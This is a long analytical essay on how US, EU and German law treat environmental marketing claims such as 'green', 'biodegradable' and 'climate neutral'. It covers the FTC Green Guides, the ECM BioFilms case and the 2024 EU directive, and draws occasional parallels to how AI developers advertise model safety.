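The FTC issued the Green Guides in response to a boom in green advertising. Around 1990, companies began selling trash bags, diapers and aerosol cans as degradable, recyclable or ozone-friendly, and federal law defined none of these words. State attorneys general acted first, mostly on their own. Several sued Mobil in 1990 over Hefty trash bags advertised as degradable, although most of the bags would end up in landfills, where they would hardly break down. Some states also wrote their own definitions of words such as "recyclable",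 so a national brand could face different tests for the same label. Trade associations petitioned the FTC for a single national interpretation of each term.

### Four versions of the same advice

The FTC issued the first Green Guides on 28 July 1992 and promised to review them after three years. It held a workshop in December 1995 and published a first revision in October 1996 (FTC 1996). A second revision followed in 1998. By 2007 green claims had multiplied so quickly that the agency began its next review a year early. It proposed changes in its *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2010) and received 340 separate comments. The FTC issued the current text, *Guides for the Use of Environmental Marketing Claims* (2012), in October 2012.

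The advice became stricter and more specific over time. In 1998 the FTC told companies to avoid or qualify a broad environmental claim unless they could prove every meaning it conveyed. In 2012 it told them not to make such a claim without a qualification. It also defined the "reasonably short period" in which degradable solid waste must break down as one year. It added a section on seals of approval, which had previously appeared in a single example, and covered carbon offsets, renewable energy and renewable materials for the first time.

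The Guides are advisory, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from them. The FTC must still prove in each case that the claim was unfair or deceptive under Section 5. A company may use wording that appears nowhere in the Guides if it can satisfy Section 5 another way. According to the FTC's *Statement of Basis and Purpose* for the 2012 revision, the Guides set no environmental performance standards and prescribe no test methods. The FTC explains what a term means to consumers, and the company must find a scientific method that can prove its claim in that sense.

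The Guides are advice and bind nobody under federal law, but several states and the District of Columbia have given them more force. California gives a company a defence under its environmental-advertising statute if the claim conforms to the Guides, and Maine, Minnesota and Rhode Island have also written them into their statutes. The District of Columbia tells its courts to give the Guides "due consideration and weight". The FTC quotes this provision in its *Brief of the Federal Trade Commission as Amicus Curiae*, filed in a case against four oil companies.

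### Five rules and their reasoning

The table sets out the rules that are most useful for comparison with safety claims.

| Claim | Meaning the FTC assigns | Evidence the company needs | Qualification that cures it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Green", "eco-friendly" (260.4) | Specific and far-reaching benefits, and perhaps no environmental harm at all | Proof of every reasonable meaning, which the FTC thinks hardly any company can have | A specific benefit beside the claim, such as "made with recycled materials", if it makes the product better overall |
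| Seal or certificate (260.6) | An independent, expert body assessed the product; if the seal gives no basis, the product also has far-reaching benefits | Proof of everything the seal conveys, even if the certifier is independent | Clear text that names the benefits the seal covers and discloses any unexpected tie to the certifier |
| "Degradable", "biodegradable" (260.8) | The whole item will return to nature within a reasonably short time after ordinary disposal; for solid waste, within one year | Scientific evidence of complete breakdown in the place where people usually dispose of the item | How fast and how far the item breaks down, and whether it does so where people usually dispose of it |
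| "Free of" a substance (260.9) | The product avoids the risks that people associate with the substance | Evidence that the substance is absent, or present only as a harmless background trace that nobody added on purpose, and that no substitute poses a similar risk | A narrower, measured claim, such as 50% less of a harmful by-product |
| "Non-toxic" (260.10) | Harmless to people and to the environment generally | Scientific evidence for both | A clear statement of what the evidence covers |

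The rule on general claims drew the most criticism, because following it in practice means no longer using the word "green" without qualification. An association of marketers argued that some products deserve the unqualified word, and gave the example of a local nursery that sells organically grown native trees for planting where tree cover has declined. The FTC replied that the nursery might still do harm through its irrigation, waste disposal and vehicles, and that customers might wrongly assume it ran on renewable energy. It admitted that a company could conceivably devise an honest unqualified claim, but thought such cases so rare that an example would confuse more people than it helped.

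A general environmental claim can still mislead when a true fact accompanies it. In one of the FTC's examples, a company calls a gas-powered lawn mower "eco-smart" because of its improved fuel efficiency. The efficiency claim is accurate, but it misleads about the improvement's importance because the gain is only a tenth of one percent. In another, a company says a rug has "50% more recycled content than before" because the recycled share rose from 2% to 3%. A company must also consider whether its improvement causes environmental harm elsewhere. If it imports recycled material from far away, it should weigh the extra fuel and pollution against the saving in new material. Some companies complained that this amounted to requiring a full life-cycle study, which assesses a product's environmental effects from raw materials to disposal. The FTC answered that a simple change, such as making a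 bottle 25% lighter, needs a much smaller analysis.

An advertisement can make an environmental claim through pictures, even if its text never mentions the environment. In one of the FTC's hypothetical examples, an advertisement shows a laser printer in a bird's nest, deep in a forest, with the words "Buy our printer. Make a change." The FTC would treat this as a general environmental claim.

Seals count as endorsements, so a company must disclose any connection with the certifier that consumers would not expect. It need not disclose an ordinary certification fee, because consumers assume that companies pay for certification. Control over the standard matters more than payment. The FTC would treat a "Certified Non-Toxic" seal as deceptive if industry members could veto changes to the certifier's standards, even if outsiders held most of the seats on the certifier's board. A trade association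 may certify products without disclosing that it is a trade association, provided that a voluntary consensus body maintains the standards and an independent auditor applies them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer's payment to an outside evaluator would be less of a problem than a right to choose the tests or veto the findings.

A company that calls a product "degradable" needs evidence that it breaks down where it ends up. A maker of trash bags may have sound tests showing that the bags decompose in soil, with water and oxygen, but the FTC considers the claim deceptive because people send trash bags to landfills and incinerators. A company can make the claim without qualification for a shampoo that breaks down in sewage, or for a plant pot that breaks down in soil after gardeners bury it with the plant.

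The rule on "free of" claims covers statements that are true but still mislead. For example, a company can mislead customers by saying that it bleaches its T-shirts without chlorine if its new process releases many of the same harmful by-products. A company can also mislead by advertising that its product lacks a substance that nobody associates with that type of product. A product that contains traces of a substance can sometimes still be called free of it. Insulation that emits a little formaldehyde can be called "formaldehyde free" if the amount is lower than is typical outdoors and does none of the harm that consumers associate with the chemical.

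"Non-toxic" is the closest of the five to "safe". The FTC reads it as a promise that the product is harmless to the environment and to everyone it might affect, including household pets. A cleaning fluid that is harmless to its user but poisons the environment therefore does not qualify. Vague hedges such as "practically non-toxic" do not narrow the claim. On the same reading, a developer that called an AI model "safe" would need evidence about people other than its users, such as victims of fraud committed with the model's help.

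### Asking consumers what "green" means

Before the 2012 revision, the FTC asked companies and campaigners for research on how consumers understood green claims. Most of the research it received covered what consumers cared about and how they shopped rather than how they understood labels, so the agency ran its own survey of 3,777 people in July and August 2009.

The polling company Harris Interactive recruited respondents from an online panel of more than four million and matched them as closely as it could to US adults by age, gender, race and region. They were not a true random sample, but the FTC thought this acceptable because it mainly wanted to compare groups randomly assigned to see different claims. Harris tested 16 claims on wrapping paper, a laundry basket and kitchen flooring, which made 48 combinations, and asked each person about two of them. Some people saw "new and improved"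 instead of an environmental claim. The FTC could subtract their answers to allow for people who would read environmental benefits into almost any favourable phrase.

On average, about half of those who saw "green" or "eco-friendly" inferred specific benefits not stated on the label. Twenty-seven percent thought the claim meant the product had no negative environmental impact. The FTC believed that few if any products could match these interpretations.

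The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for business interests, objected that the questionnaire suggested the answers by listing possible benefits, and predicted that hardly anyone would have mentioned them unprompted. But the survey began with open questions about what the claim suggested, and 53% of respondents named at least one specific environmental characteristic. A third said the product contained recycled materials. Advertising associations also objected that respondents had not seen real advertisements. The FTC thought real advertisements would only strengthen the impression. That is plausible for pictures of forests, but the survey did not test it.

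Some commenters wanted the FTC to discourage the word "green" even when companies explained it. The FTC tested the word's effect by comparing "green - made with recycled materials" and similar phrases with plain statements such as "made with recycled materials". Thirty-one percent of people inferred further benefits from the qualified green claims, compared with 23% for the specific claims alone. About 16% took the qualified claims to mean that the product had no negative impact, compared with 10% for the specific claims. The FTC concluded that the general word added little harm and allowed companies to use it with a qualification.

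That is a sensible comparison, but the qualification fixes only part of the problem. About the same share of people misread the qualified green claims as had misread "The Safe Tire", and Firestone lost the case over that claim. The FTC apparently accepted some misunderstanding so that companies could describe real improvements.

The survey left out some topics in the Guides, such as seals. The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, suggested that consumers might see some seals as a recommendation and others only as a check against a standard, and said a survey could settle the question. The FTC acknowledged that its evidence about consumers was incomplete and that it could not always predict which claims would deceive them.

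### ECM BioFilms and the meaning of "biodegradable"

A case against ECM BioFilms, an Ohio company that sold an additive for making plastic biodegrade, seriously tested the FTC's reading of the scientific word "biodegradable." Judge Stranch (2017) recounts in *ECM BioFilms, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* that the company's advertising at first gave no timetable, saying only that the plastic would last about as long as wood or sticks. Its customers, who made plastic goods, wanted a timeframe, and in 2009 or 2010 ECM began to say that the plastic would "fully biodegrade" in a landfill within nine months to five years. It also supplied an "ECM Biodegradable" logo, which, or similar wording, appeared on millions of straws, bags, bottles and food containers.

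After the 2012 Guides appeared, ECM added an asterisked note that the process would take "some period greater than a year". It kept the earlier figure on its website until late 2013. The FTC filed a complaint in October 2013.

ECM could not defend its claim of nine months to five years, because every expert in the case, including its own, agreed that the claim was false. One estimated that the plastic would take 30 to 100 years to biodegrade in a landfill. ECM's appeal concerned the word "biodegradable" on its own. The company said the word described an intrinsic property of a material, meaning that microbes can break it down, at a rate that depends on the surroundings. Scientists who study this property measure rates and do not usually estimate how long complete breakdown will take.

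The best available method was D5511, a laboratory protocol that measures how far plastic biodegrades without oxygen, roughly as in a landfill. ECM cited nineteen such tests. In one, plastic with its additive biodegraded by 49.28% in 900 days, compared with 0.1152% for ordinary plastic. The FTC cited thirteen tests that it said found no acceleration. It did not need to win that dispute, because the protocol instructs users not to rely on its results for an unqualified "biodegradable" claim or project them beyond the length of the test. Even ECM's best result therefore supported only a claim about the first 900 days, not one about complete decomposition.

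Both sides also surveyed consumers. The FTC's expert, Shane Frederick of Yale, collected nearly 29,000 responses online. He measured how many people expected a plastic item to decompose fully within five years, with and without the label.

| Plastic item | Without the label | With "biodegradable" |
|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 13% | 44% to 49% |
| "Tupperware" container | 16% | 44% |
| Bag | 21% | 41% |

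ECM's expert, David Stewart of Loyola Marymount University, telephoned 400 people and asked how long something biodegradable would take to decompose. Of those who gave a number and a unit of time, 64% said five years or less, but this was only 23% of the whole sample because most people gave no usable figure.

The administrative law judge found problems with Frederick's method and ruled in January 2015 that the FTC had not proved the unqualified word "biodegradable" misleading. In *Biodegradable Plastics Claim Upheld Against FTC Challenge* (PR Newswire, 2015), ECM emphasised that he had rejected the one-year meaning in the Green Guides. That October, the full Commission reversed his ruling on the unqualified word, finding that it implied complete breakdown within five years (FTC, 2015). Commissioner Maureen Ohlhausen dissented from this finding because she considered the survey evidence unreliable.

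On appeal, ECM argued that it was unreasonable to expect such rapid decomposition, since "nothing biodegrades within five years" in a landfill. The Sixth Circuit rejected the argument in 2017, reasoning that the public's impression was what mattered and that a reasonable consumer could be wrong about the science. The court did not have to decide how good Frederick's survey was, because the survey from ECM's own expert was enough to support the finding. An AI developer could face the same difficulty with a word such as "robust", which might have a narrow meaning in its research papers and a much broader one for the public.

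*FTC Bans "Biodegradable" on Products*, an article by ECM's lawyers at Emord & Associates, objects that wood, paper and even bananas would fail the five-year test. The objection has some scientific merit, but the title overstates the FTC's order. ECM may call its plastic biodegradable if it states either how long complete decomposition takes or how far and how fast the product breaks down, in which case it must add that decomposition might not continue beyond that point. If the product will not decompose where people normally dispose of it, ECM must also say what kind of facility is necessary and whether customers have access to one. D5511 results can support a suitably limited claim.

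ECM offered a simpler disclaimer, that no scientific test establishes how long complete biodegradation takes. The FTC refused because this general statement of uncertainty would not have corrected what consumers had specifically misunderstood, the speed and extent of decomposition.

The order survived ECM's First Amendment challenge partly because the court treated it as a requirement to add information rather than a ban on speech. The court asked only whether the required information was reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. The government can meet this test more easily than the one that defeated the FTC's demand for a second clinical trial in *POM*. A regulator therefore has a better chance of defending a rule that makes a company explain "biodegradable" than one that prohibits the word.

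The decision left two different time limits for solid waste to decompose, one year in the Guides and five in ECM's order. The one-year limit remains in the Guides, although, according to National Law Review, the Commission questioned the consumer survey behind it and did not say whether other companies still had to meet it.

### Penalties for "bamboo"

ECM did not have to pay a penalty because the FTC had only ordered it to change its claims. In 2022, Kohl's paid $2.5 million and Walmart paid $3 million to settle complaints about sheets, towels and other textiles. The FTC alleged that since at least January 2015 each retailer had sold at least two dozen rayon products as bamboo. Manufacturers can make rayon from bamboo, but the process uses toxic chemicals and releases hazardous pollutants. The retailers had advertised some of the products as "free of harmful chemicals, using clean, non-toxic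 materials".

The FTC used its Penalty Offense Authority, which it used again the following year in its notice to sellers of health products. This authority requires earlier decisions, and the agency already had them on mislabelled textiles. It had also sent warning letters to 78 retailers, including these two, according to Davis+Gilbert's *$5.5 Million FTC Settlements for Bamboo Textile and Environmental Benefit Claims*. Constantine Cannon (2022) dates the warning to the two retailers to 2010, so they kept selling textiles as "bamboo" for years after learning the agency's position.

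The penalties depended mainly on the word "bamboo", although the cases are often cited as punishment for greenwashing. The FTC attributed the penalties to violations of the Textile Act, a federal law on fibre labels, by companies that had received notice. The agency also challenged the retailers' environmental claims in the same complaints, and the settlements prohibit the retailers from repeating those claims without evidence. But the textile decisions would not have supported the same penalties against a company that labelled its fibres correctly and merely called them "eco-friendly".

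A breach of the Guides cannot support a penalty of this kind, because the Guides are not a decision that particular conduct broke the law. *ECM* is such a decision, and the FTC could presumably use it to put other sellers of "biodegradable" plastic on notice. So before the agency can penalise a new type of claim, it must win a case about similar conduct and make sure that companies know about the decision.

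### A review without a revision

The FTC opened another review of the Guides in December 2022. It asked for comments on recycling, climate claims and words such as "sustainable", and on whether to turn any of the guidance into binding rules. It held a workshop on recyclable claims in May 2023. The October 2012 text was still in force on 14 July 2026, and the FTC had relied on the Guides in court as recently as the previous December.

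The FTC left some gaps in the Guides deliberately. In 2012 it gave no advice on "sustainable", "natural" or "organic", although it had included "sustainable" in its survey. In 2014 it planned a second survey of 8,000 people about environmental terms. The Guides still have no section on any of the three words.

Climate claims have since become much more common, but the Guides give little advice on them. Companies that sell carbon offsets must calculate the reductions properly and sell each one only once. They must disclose if a reduction is two or more years away, and may not sell one that the law already required. The FTC declined to define "carbon offset" or "additionality", the idea that a reduction would not have happened without the project. It explained that consumers knew little about offsets, experts disagreed about how to prove them, and its authority was limited. The Guides do not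 mention "net zero".

The Green Guides apply to the marketing of products, packages and services, and offer little guidance on a company's general promises or reputation. This omission would matter in a similar guide for AI, since developers often describe their commitment to safety as well as the properties of a model.

The same omission now matters in the District of Columbia's case against ExxonMobil, Shell, BP and Chevron. In its brief supporting the companies, the FTC argues that their advertisements about sustainability and corporate reputation are puffery, and that their "cleaner" and "greener" claims for particular products are not deceptive because the companies qualified them. It also argues that the court should judge the statements that consumers saw together rather than combine years of corporate messages. Newsroom America's *FTC Backs Oil and Gas Defendants in D.C. Climate Deception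 Case* (2026) reports the agency's view that the District's theory departs from the Green Guides.

The agency's position is easier to defend for the qualified product claims than for the image advertising. The Guides recommend qualifications, but they also warn that an ad showing a printer in a bird's nest can imply far-reaching environmental benefits without an express claim. A court could reasonably use that example against a company that relied on similar imagery to sell fuel. The local statute requires the District's judge to give weight to the FTC's interpretation, but she does not have to accept it.

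## EU law on misleading green claims since 2005

The Green Guides are advice on how a general ban on deception applies to words such as "green". The European Union also began with a general ban, but in 2024 it added rules on green claims to the law. A company can break some of these rules even if nobody proves that its claim influenced a buyer.

### The general ban and Article 12

The general ban comes from the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2005/29/EC* (2005), known as the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A directive sets out what member states' own laws must achieve, so companies answer to national laws and enforcers. This one applies to all goods and services, but only to what businesses tell consumers. It does not cover communications for investors, such as annual reports, or sales between businesses, which member states may regulate as they choose. It would therefore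 cover marketing a chatbot to the public, but not pitching the same model to a bank.

A company commits a misleading action if it gives false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive the average consumer even though every statement is correct. The deception must also be likely to change a consumer's decision about the product, such as whether to buy it or keep it. It must concern a subject listed in the directive, such as the product's benefits, its risks or "the results and material features of tests or checks carried out on the product". An inaccurate account of safety testing clearly fits that last description. A company can also mislead by breaking a code of conduct it has told consumers it follows, if the broken commitment was firm and verifiable rather than an aspiration.

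A company makes a misleading omission when it leaves out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, or when it hides that information, words it unclearly or provides it too late. Authorities must take into account the limits of the medium, such as a small label, and any steps the company took to provide the information elsewhere.

Under the directive, the average consumer test "is not a statistical test". National courts and authorities judge for themselves how people would typically react, and do not have to commission surveys. The FTC, by contrast, used a large consumer survey to argue about one word in *ECM BioFilms*. The European approach is much cheaper for enforcers, but it makes it harder for a company to predict how a court will read its advertisement.

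Article 12 requires that courts and authorities have the power to make a company produce evidence that a factual claim is accurate, if the demand seems appropriate in the circumstances and takes account of the legitimate interests of everyone involved. If the company produces no evidence, or too little, the court or authority may treat the claim as inaccurate.

This burden is lighter than the American one. The FTC asks what evidence a company held when it published a claim, whereas Article 12 concerns whether the claim is accurate and does not specify when the company must have obtained its evidence. If a university later measured a 99% success rate for the developer that had advertised that figure without running any tests, the developer could use the result to defend itself under Article 12. If nobody ever measured the rate, it could lose in Europe as well as in the United States. Article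 12 is therefore closer to a falsity rule under which the company, rather than the enforcer, may lose if there is no evidence. The directive leaves the burden of proof to national law and lets the court or authority decide whether to ask for evidence, so the company does not automatically bear this risk.

The directive gives enforcers more help with remedies. Competitors and others with a legitimate interest can sue or complain to an authority, depending on the country. A court or authority can stop a misleading claim, or prohibit one that is about to be published, without proof that anyone lost money or that the company was careless. Member states set their own penalties. EU Monitor explains that, under a 2019 amendment, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of turnover, or €2 million if turnover is unknown, when authorities from several countries act together on a major cross-border case.

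### The case for stricter rules

Misleading green claims were already unlawful under the 2005 directive, but they remained common. The European Commission, which proposes EU legislation, supported its argument for more specific rules with three sets of figures.

A 2020 study for the Commission assessed 150 environmental claims on products and in advertisements across many product categories. The assessors applied the principles of the 2005 directive, checking whether each claim was clear, unambiguous, accurate and verifiable. They concluded that 53.3% gave vague, misleading or unfounded information and that 40% had no substantiation.

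Campaigners often present the first figure as a fact about the whole market. The European Environmental Bureau's *New EU greenwashing law makes sustainable shopping easier*, a press release from a federation of environmental groups, says that three out of four products on the EU market carry a green claim and that over half of these claims are vague, misleading or unfounded. But even a random sample of 150 would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points either way. The category of vague, misleading or unfounded claims is also broad, covering both a company that writes "eco-friendly" without explanation and one that invents a figure. A claim can also be unsubstantiated without being false.

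The second set of figures came from a "sweep", a coordinated check of websites by the Commission and national consumer authorities in late 2020. After a broader screening, they examined 344 claims that seemed dubious, in sectors such as clothing, cosmetics and household equipment. In 57.5% of cases, the company gave too little information to judge the claim's accuracy. In 59%, it offered no easily accessible evidence, and in 37%, it used vague words such as "conscious" or "sustainable". The authorities had reason to believe that 42% of the claims were false or deceptive and might be unlawful.

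The authorities had picked these claims because they looked suspicious, so the share of deceptive claims among all online green claims was probably lower than 42%. The figure also reflects the authorities' suspicions rather than legal findings. They had looked at what companies published, and a company with no evidence on its website may have plenty in its files.

The third was a count of about 230 sustainability labels in the EU, almost half of which had weak or no verification. Each label counted once, whether it appeared on a hundred packages or ten million. The count could not show how often shoppers relied on badly verified labels, or how many products carrying them fell short of what the label promised.

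Together, the figures are good evidence that European consumers had trouble checking green claims. They are weaker evidence that the general law was inadequate, since most of the practices the reviewers criticised were arguably unlawful already and the authorities may have brought too few cases. Specific rules do make those cases easier to bring. Under the general ban, an authority must establish how the average consumer would read a claim and whether it would affect a decision. The 2005 directive also has a blacklist, Annex I, of practices that are unfair in all circumstances. The European Commission's *Questions & Answers* (2026) explains that an authority relying on the blacklist need not show any effect on the consumer's decision.

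### The ban on generic claims

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* (2024), known as the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, amends the 2005 directive and adds several kinds of environmental marketing to its blacklist. It defines an environmental claim as any voluntary commercial message that states or implies that a product or company has a positive impact or no impact on the environment, does less damage than others, or has improved its impact over time. Pictures, company names and brand names can convey such a claim.

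An environmental claim is generic if a company makes it in speech or writing without giving the specifics clearly and prominently on the same medium. The directive's examples include "green", "eco-friendly", "energy efficient" and "biodegradable". A company may use such a term without further explanation only if it can demonstrate "recognised excellent environmental performance" relevant to the claim.

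A product can qualify for a generic green claim in three ways. It can earn the EU Ecolabel, earn an officially recognised national or regional environmental label of a similar type, such as Germany's Blue Angel or the Nordic Swan, or reach the top level under another EU law, such as class A for energy efficiency. A company's own research does not qualify, however rigorous. The US rule requires a company's evidence to be good enough for its claim, whereas the EU rule requires the product to have met a standard that public authorities already recognise, which is much easier to enforce. However, if no such standard exists for a product, its maker cannot use the generic word alone, even if the product deserves it.

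The standard must also match the wording of the claim. A class A energy rating supports "energy efficient", but the EU Ecolabel does not support "biodegradable" unless its criteria for that type of product cover biodegradability. No environmental standard is enough on its own for "sustainable" or "responsible", because those words also concern social matters such as working conditions.

The EU lets a product with the Ecolabel use an unqualified "green", which the FTC advises against, but otherwise their practical advice is much the same. They would differ more in a dispute like *ECM BioFilms*. If a shop sold plastic bags marked only "biodegradable", a European authority could object that this was a listed generic claim with no specification and no recognised standard to support it. The authority would not need to find out how quickly people expected the bags to decompose.

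The European Commission has explained how it reads the harder cases, though its readings do not bind the courts. A picture of green leaves is not a generic claim on its own, but it may become part of one when it appears beside words. A brand name containing "eco" or "green" is an environmental claim if it is likely to make the average consumer think of the environment, and registering the name as a trade mark does not exempt it from the rules. If a package has no room for an explanation, the company should generally leave the claim off.

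A separate EU law on chemical labelling sets a stricter rule for paints, detergents and other chemical mixtures. Their labels may not say "non-toxic", "non-harmful" or "ecological", even if the product has the EU Ecolabel. The FTC, by contrast, allows "non-toxic" with sufficient evidence.

A specific claim, such as "100% of energy used to produce this packaging comes from renewable sources", is not covered by the ban on generic claims. It must still be accurate, and an authority can demand evidence for it under Article 12. But the 2024 directive prescribes no method for proving such a claim. The Commission tried to fill this gap with a separate proposal, the Green Claims Directive.

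### Labels, partial truths and offsets

The second ban concerns sustainability labels, which are voluntary marks that promote a product, process or business for its environmental or social qualities. A company may display one only if a public authority established it or it belongs to a certification scheme. The scheme must publish its requirements, consult experts and stakeholders when developing them, and accept any company willing and able to comply. It must also have a procedure for suspending or withdrawing the label, and a third party independent of the scheme's owner and the company must monitor compliance. Before using a label, the company must check the scheme's published terms.

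These conditions govern how a scheme operates, but each scheme still sets its own requirements, so a label with a low standard could qualify if an independent body monitored it properly. The European Commission accepts that a company may own the scheme whose label it displays, as long as the monitor is a separate legal entity and competitors can join on fair terms. The rules should eliminate unmonitored labels, but shoppers will still have to find out what each remaining label requires.

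The third ban covers claims about a whole product or business that are true only of a part. A company may not suggest that a whole product is "made with recycled material" if only the packaging is, or that it uses only renewable energy if several of its facilities still burn fossil fuels. It may say that it has reduced its fossil fuel use across the business if that is accurate and verifiable. A similar problem could arise in AI if a developer tested a model for only one danger and then advertised it as safe.

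The fourth ban covers claims, based on offsets, that a product has a neutral, reduced or positive effect on greenhouse gas emissions. Offsets are payments for emission cuts or carbon storage elsewhere. The legislators reasoned that these claims suggest the product itself does no harm, and that an offset outside the product's value chain is not equivalent to a reduction within it. The FTC's advice on offsets mainly concerns honest accounting, but the European ban applies even if the accounting is perfect.

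The table uses invented statements by an airline to show how small changes in wording can bring a neutrality claim under different rules.

| Statement to consumers | Treatment under the amended directive |
|---|---|
| "This flight is climate neutral", because the airline pays for tree planting | Unlawful in all circumstances |
| "We are a climate-neutral airline", with no explanation | Unlawful as a generic claim unless the airline can show recognised excellent performance |
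| "We offset our company's emissions by paying for tree planting" | Outside the offsetting ban, but unlawful if misleading |
| "We will be climate neutral by 2040" | Judged case by case; the airline needs a public plan and independent checks |
| "We paid for tree planting last year" | Lawful if the airline does not present it misleadingly |

A product can still carry a neutrality claim if its own life cycle supports one. The European Commission gives the example of certain products made from plant or other biological material, which can store more carbon dioxide than their value chain emits. A company making this claim would need a proper life-cycle assessment.

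Another addition to the blacklist bans a company from presenting something the law requires of every product in a category as a distinctive feature of its own product. The directive's example is an advertisement that a product lacks a chemical already illegal in all such products. The wording covers any legal requirement, not only environmental ones, so a company selling AI products to consumers could break this rule by advertising a compulsory safety test as evidence of unusual care.

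### Promises about the future

A company cannot prove in 2026 that it will be carbon neutral in 2040, so the directive instead requires evidence that it has a serious plan. The company must back any environmental claim about future performance with clear, objective and verifiable public commitments, set out in a detailed and realistic plan. The plan must include measurable targets with dates and the means of achieving them, such as a budget. An independent expert must verify it regularly, and consumers must be able to see the findings.

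This rule is not on the blacklist, so an authority must still show that an unsupported promise was likely to affect the average consumer's decision. According to the European Commission, the expert can be a private auditor or consultancy, and a check every year or two would be good practice. The company chooses the expert and is responsible for ensuring that the expert is competent and free of conflicts of interest.

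US law can punish a company that fails to perform a service it promised, but by then customers may have relied on the promise for years. The European rule lets an authority challenge a promise as soon as the company makes it. The rule applies only to promises about environmental performance, so it would not cover an AI developer's promise to keep monitoring a model after release.

### The German "klimaneutral" ruling

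Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, ruled on a climate-neutrality claim under the general law on 27 June 2024, before the new rules applied. A manufacturer of fruit gums and liquorice had advertised in a food trade newspaper that it had produced all its products "klimaneutral" (climate neutral) since 2021. The advertisement carried a logo that referred readers to the website of ClimatePartner, a company that arranges offsets. Manufacturing still produced emissions, which the manufacturer offset by supporting climate projects through ClimatePartner. An association that combats unfair competition sued the manufacturer.

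Two lower courts had sided with the company. The appeal court thought that readers of a trade newspaper would know a company can become neutral by avoiding or offsetting emissions, and that they could find the details online.

The Federal Court of Justice reversed the decision because "klimaneutral" could mean either that the company had cut its own emissions or that it had paid to offset them. The court did not regard these as equivalent, since reducing emissions takes priority over offsetting in protecting the climate. It applied the strict approach that German courts take to health advertising, where the risk of misleading people is particularly high. A company that uses an ambiguous environmental term must normally explain it in the advertisement itself, and an explanation on a website is not enough.

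The new EU rules also require a company to specify what a generic claim means on the same medium as the claim. However, the Commission accepts a QR code as a way to direct consumers to a climate plan or an expert's findings. Readers need to know what a claim means when they see it, but those who want to examine the evidence can look it up. A similar division would suit AI developers, who could say briefly in an advertisement what they mean by "safe" and leave the evidence to a system card, which would be too long to include.

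The sweet maker could have kept its claim under the 2024 ruling by adding a short explanation of its offsets. That explanation would no longer be enough, because the new directive bans companies from using offsets to claim that a consumer product is neutral.

### Since 27 September 2026

Member states had until 27 March 2026 to adopt the necessary national laws and had to apply them from 27 September, when the rules took effect (Clancy, 2026, *What to know about the EU's updated anti-greenwashing law*). According to the European Commission's *Commission takes action to ensure complete and timely transposition of EU directives*, published in May, 20 of the 27 member states, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands, had not notified the Commission of complete legislation. The Commission opened infringement proceedings against all 20 and gave them two months to reply. The seven it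 did not name were Denmark, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia.

Such delays weaken the new bans because a directive alone cannot impose duties on a private company. Until a country writes the blacklist entries into its own law, its authorities must rely on the older general ban, though courts should interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as they can.

Companies were more worried about packaging they had already printed. In December 2025, European business associations complained in EuroCommerce's *Businesses urge European Commission to allow continued sale of products* (2025) that the directive had no transitional provisions and would cause unnecessary waste and costs. The Commission answered that the rules also cover goods already made or on the shelves. Companies could put stickers over unlawful claims or correct them with information at the point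 of sale.

National consumer authorities then offered companies some relief. The Consumer Protection Cooperation Network's *Common understanding on old stock situations* (2026), published in June, says that authorities may phase in enforcement where a company faces genuine difficulties with old stock, and may ask for corrections before considering penalties. They may consider the volume of stock, its shelf life, and the company's size and efforts to comply, and may decide not to require products to be recalled or destroyed. They may look first at online claims, which are easy to change, and at claims that regulators had already challenged under the old rules. The understanding sets no end date, because products that sell within weeks need less time than those that stay in a warehouse for years. Business groups welcomed it in EuroCommerce's *Business organisations welcome pragmatic approach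 of CPC authorities on legacy (old) stocks* (2026).

This relief is not legally binding, and it expressly leaves national authorities and courts free to act in individual cases. It may offer little protection in Germany, where competitors and associations bring many unfair-advertising cases directly to the civil courts. In *DUH begrüßt neue EU-Richtlinie EmpCo gegen Greenwashing*, a press release welcoming the German legislation, the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe has already said that it will continue its spot checks of companies and products and take legal action against violations.

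## Requiring proof before a green claim is made: the EU proposal and Canada's law, 2023 to 2026

The Commission proposed the Green Claims Directive on 22 March 2023 to complement the bans on vague claims. It would have required a company to get an outside body's approval before publishing a green claim. Canada's simpler 2024 law required companies to have proof before making such claims but left any official check until afterwards. By the end of 2026, the Commission had moved to withdraw its proposal and Canada had repealed part of its law.

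### From evidence to certificate

The EU proposal covered voluntary claims to consumers, in words or on an environmental label. It excluded pictures on their own and claims that other EU laws already regulated, such as those about organic food.

Suppose a company with 40 employees wants to print "bottle made from 70% recycled plastic" on its shampoo. Under the proposed articles, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2023)166*, it would first have to assess the claim using widely recognised scientific evidence. The company would have to specify that the claim concerns the bottle and not the shampoo, and show that the recycled content makes a significant difference over the product's life cycle and that no law already requires it. It would also have to report whether the bottle is significantly better than is usual for shampoo, and check whether using recycled plastic causes significant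 harm elsewhere, such as water pollution. It would have to use its own measurements where it had them and could rely on published data for the rest.

Comparative claims had to meet further requirements. A company whose label said "40% more recycled plastic than before" would need equivalent data on the old and new bottles and would have to name the baseline year. The improvement also had to be significant and no more than five years old.

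The company would then submit the claim and the evidence to a verifier, an accredited body independent of the company and free of conflicts of interest. If satisfied, the verifier would issue a certificate of conformity, and the company could put the claim on the bottle only after receiving it. Authorities throughout the EU would recognise the certificate, so the company would not have to repeat the process in each country.

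The certificate did not protect a company from action under the 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. Article 10 of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) left national authorities and courts free to judge a certified claim under that directive, even though the accompanying memorandum assured businesses that authorities in other member states would not challenge it. A company could therefore pay for verification and still lose a case because consumers understood its label more broadly than the verifier did.

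The company had to publish its evidence with the claim, on paper or through a web link or QR code, but could withhold trade secrets. The evidence included the underlying studies and calculations (with their assumptions and limits), the certificate, the verifier's contact details and a summary that consumers could understand. Few shoppers would have read the studies, judging by the FTC's experience in 1971, but competitors and campaigners probably would have.

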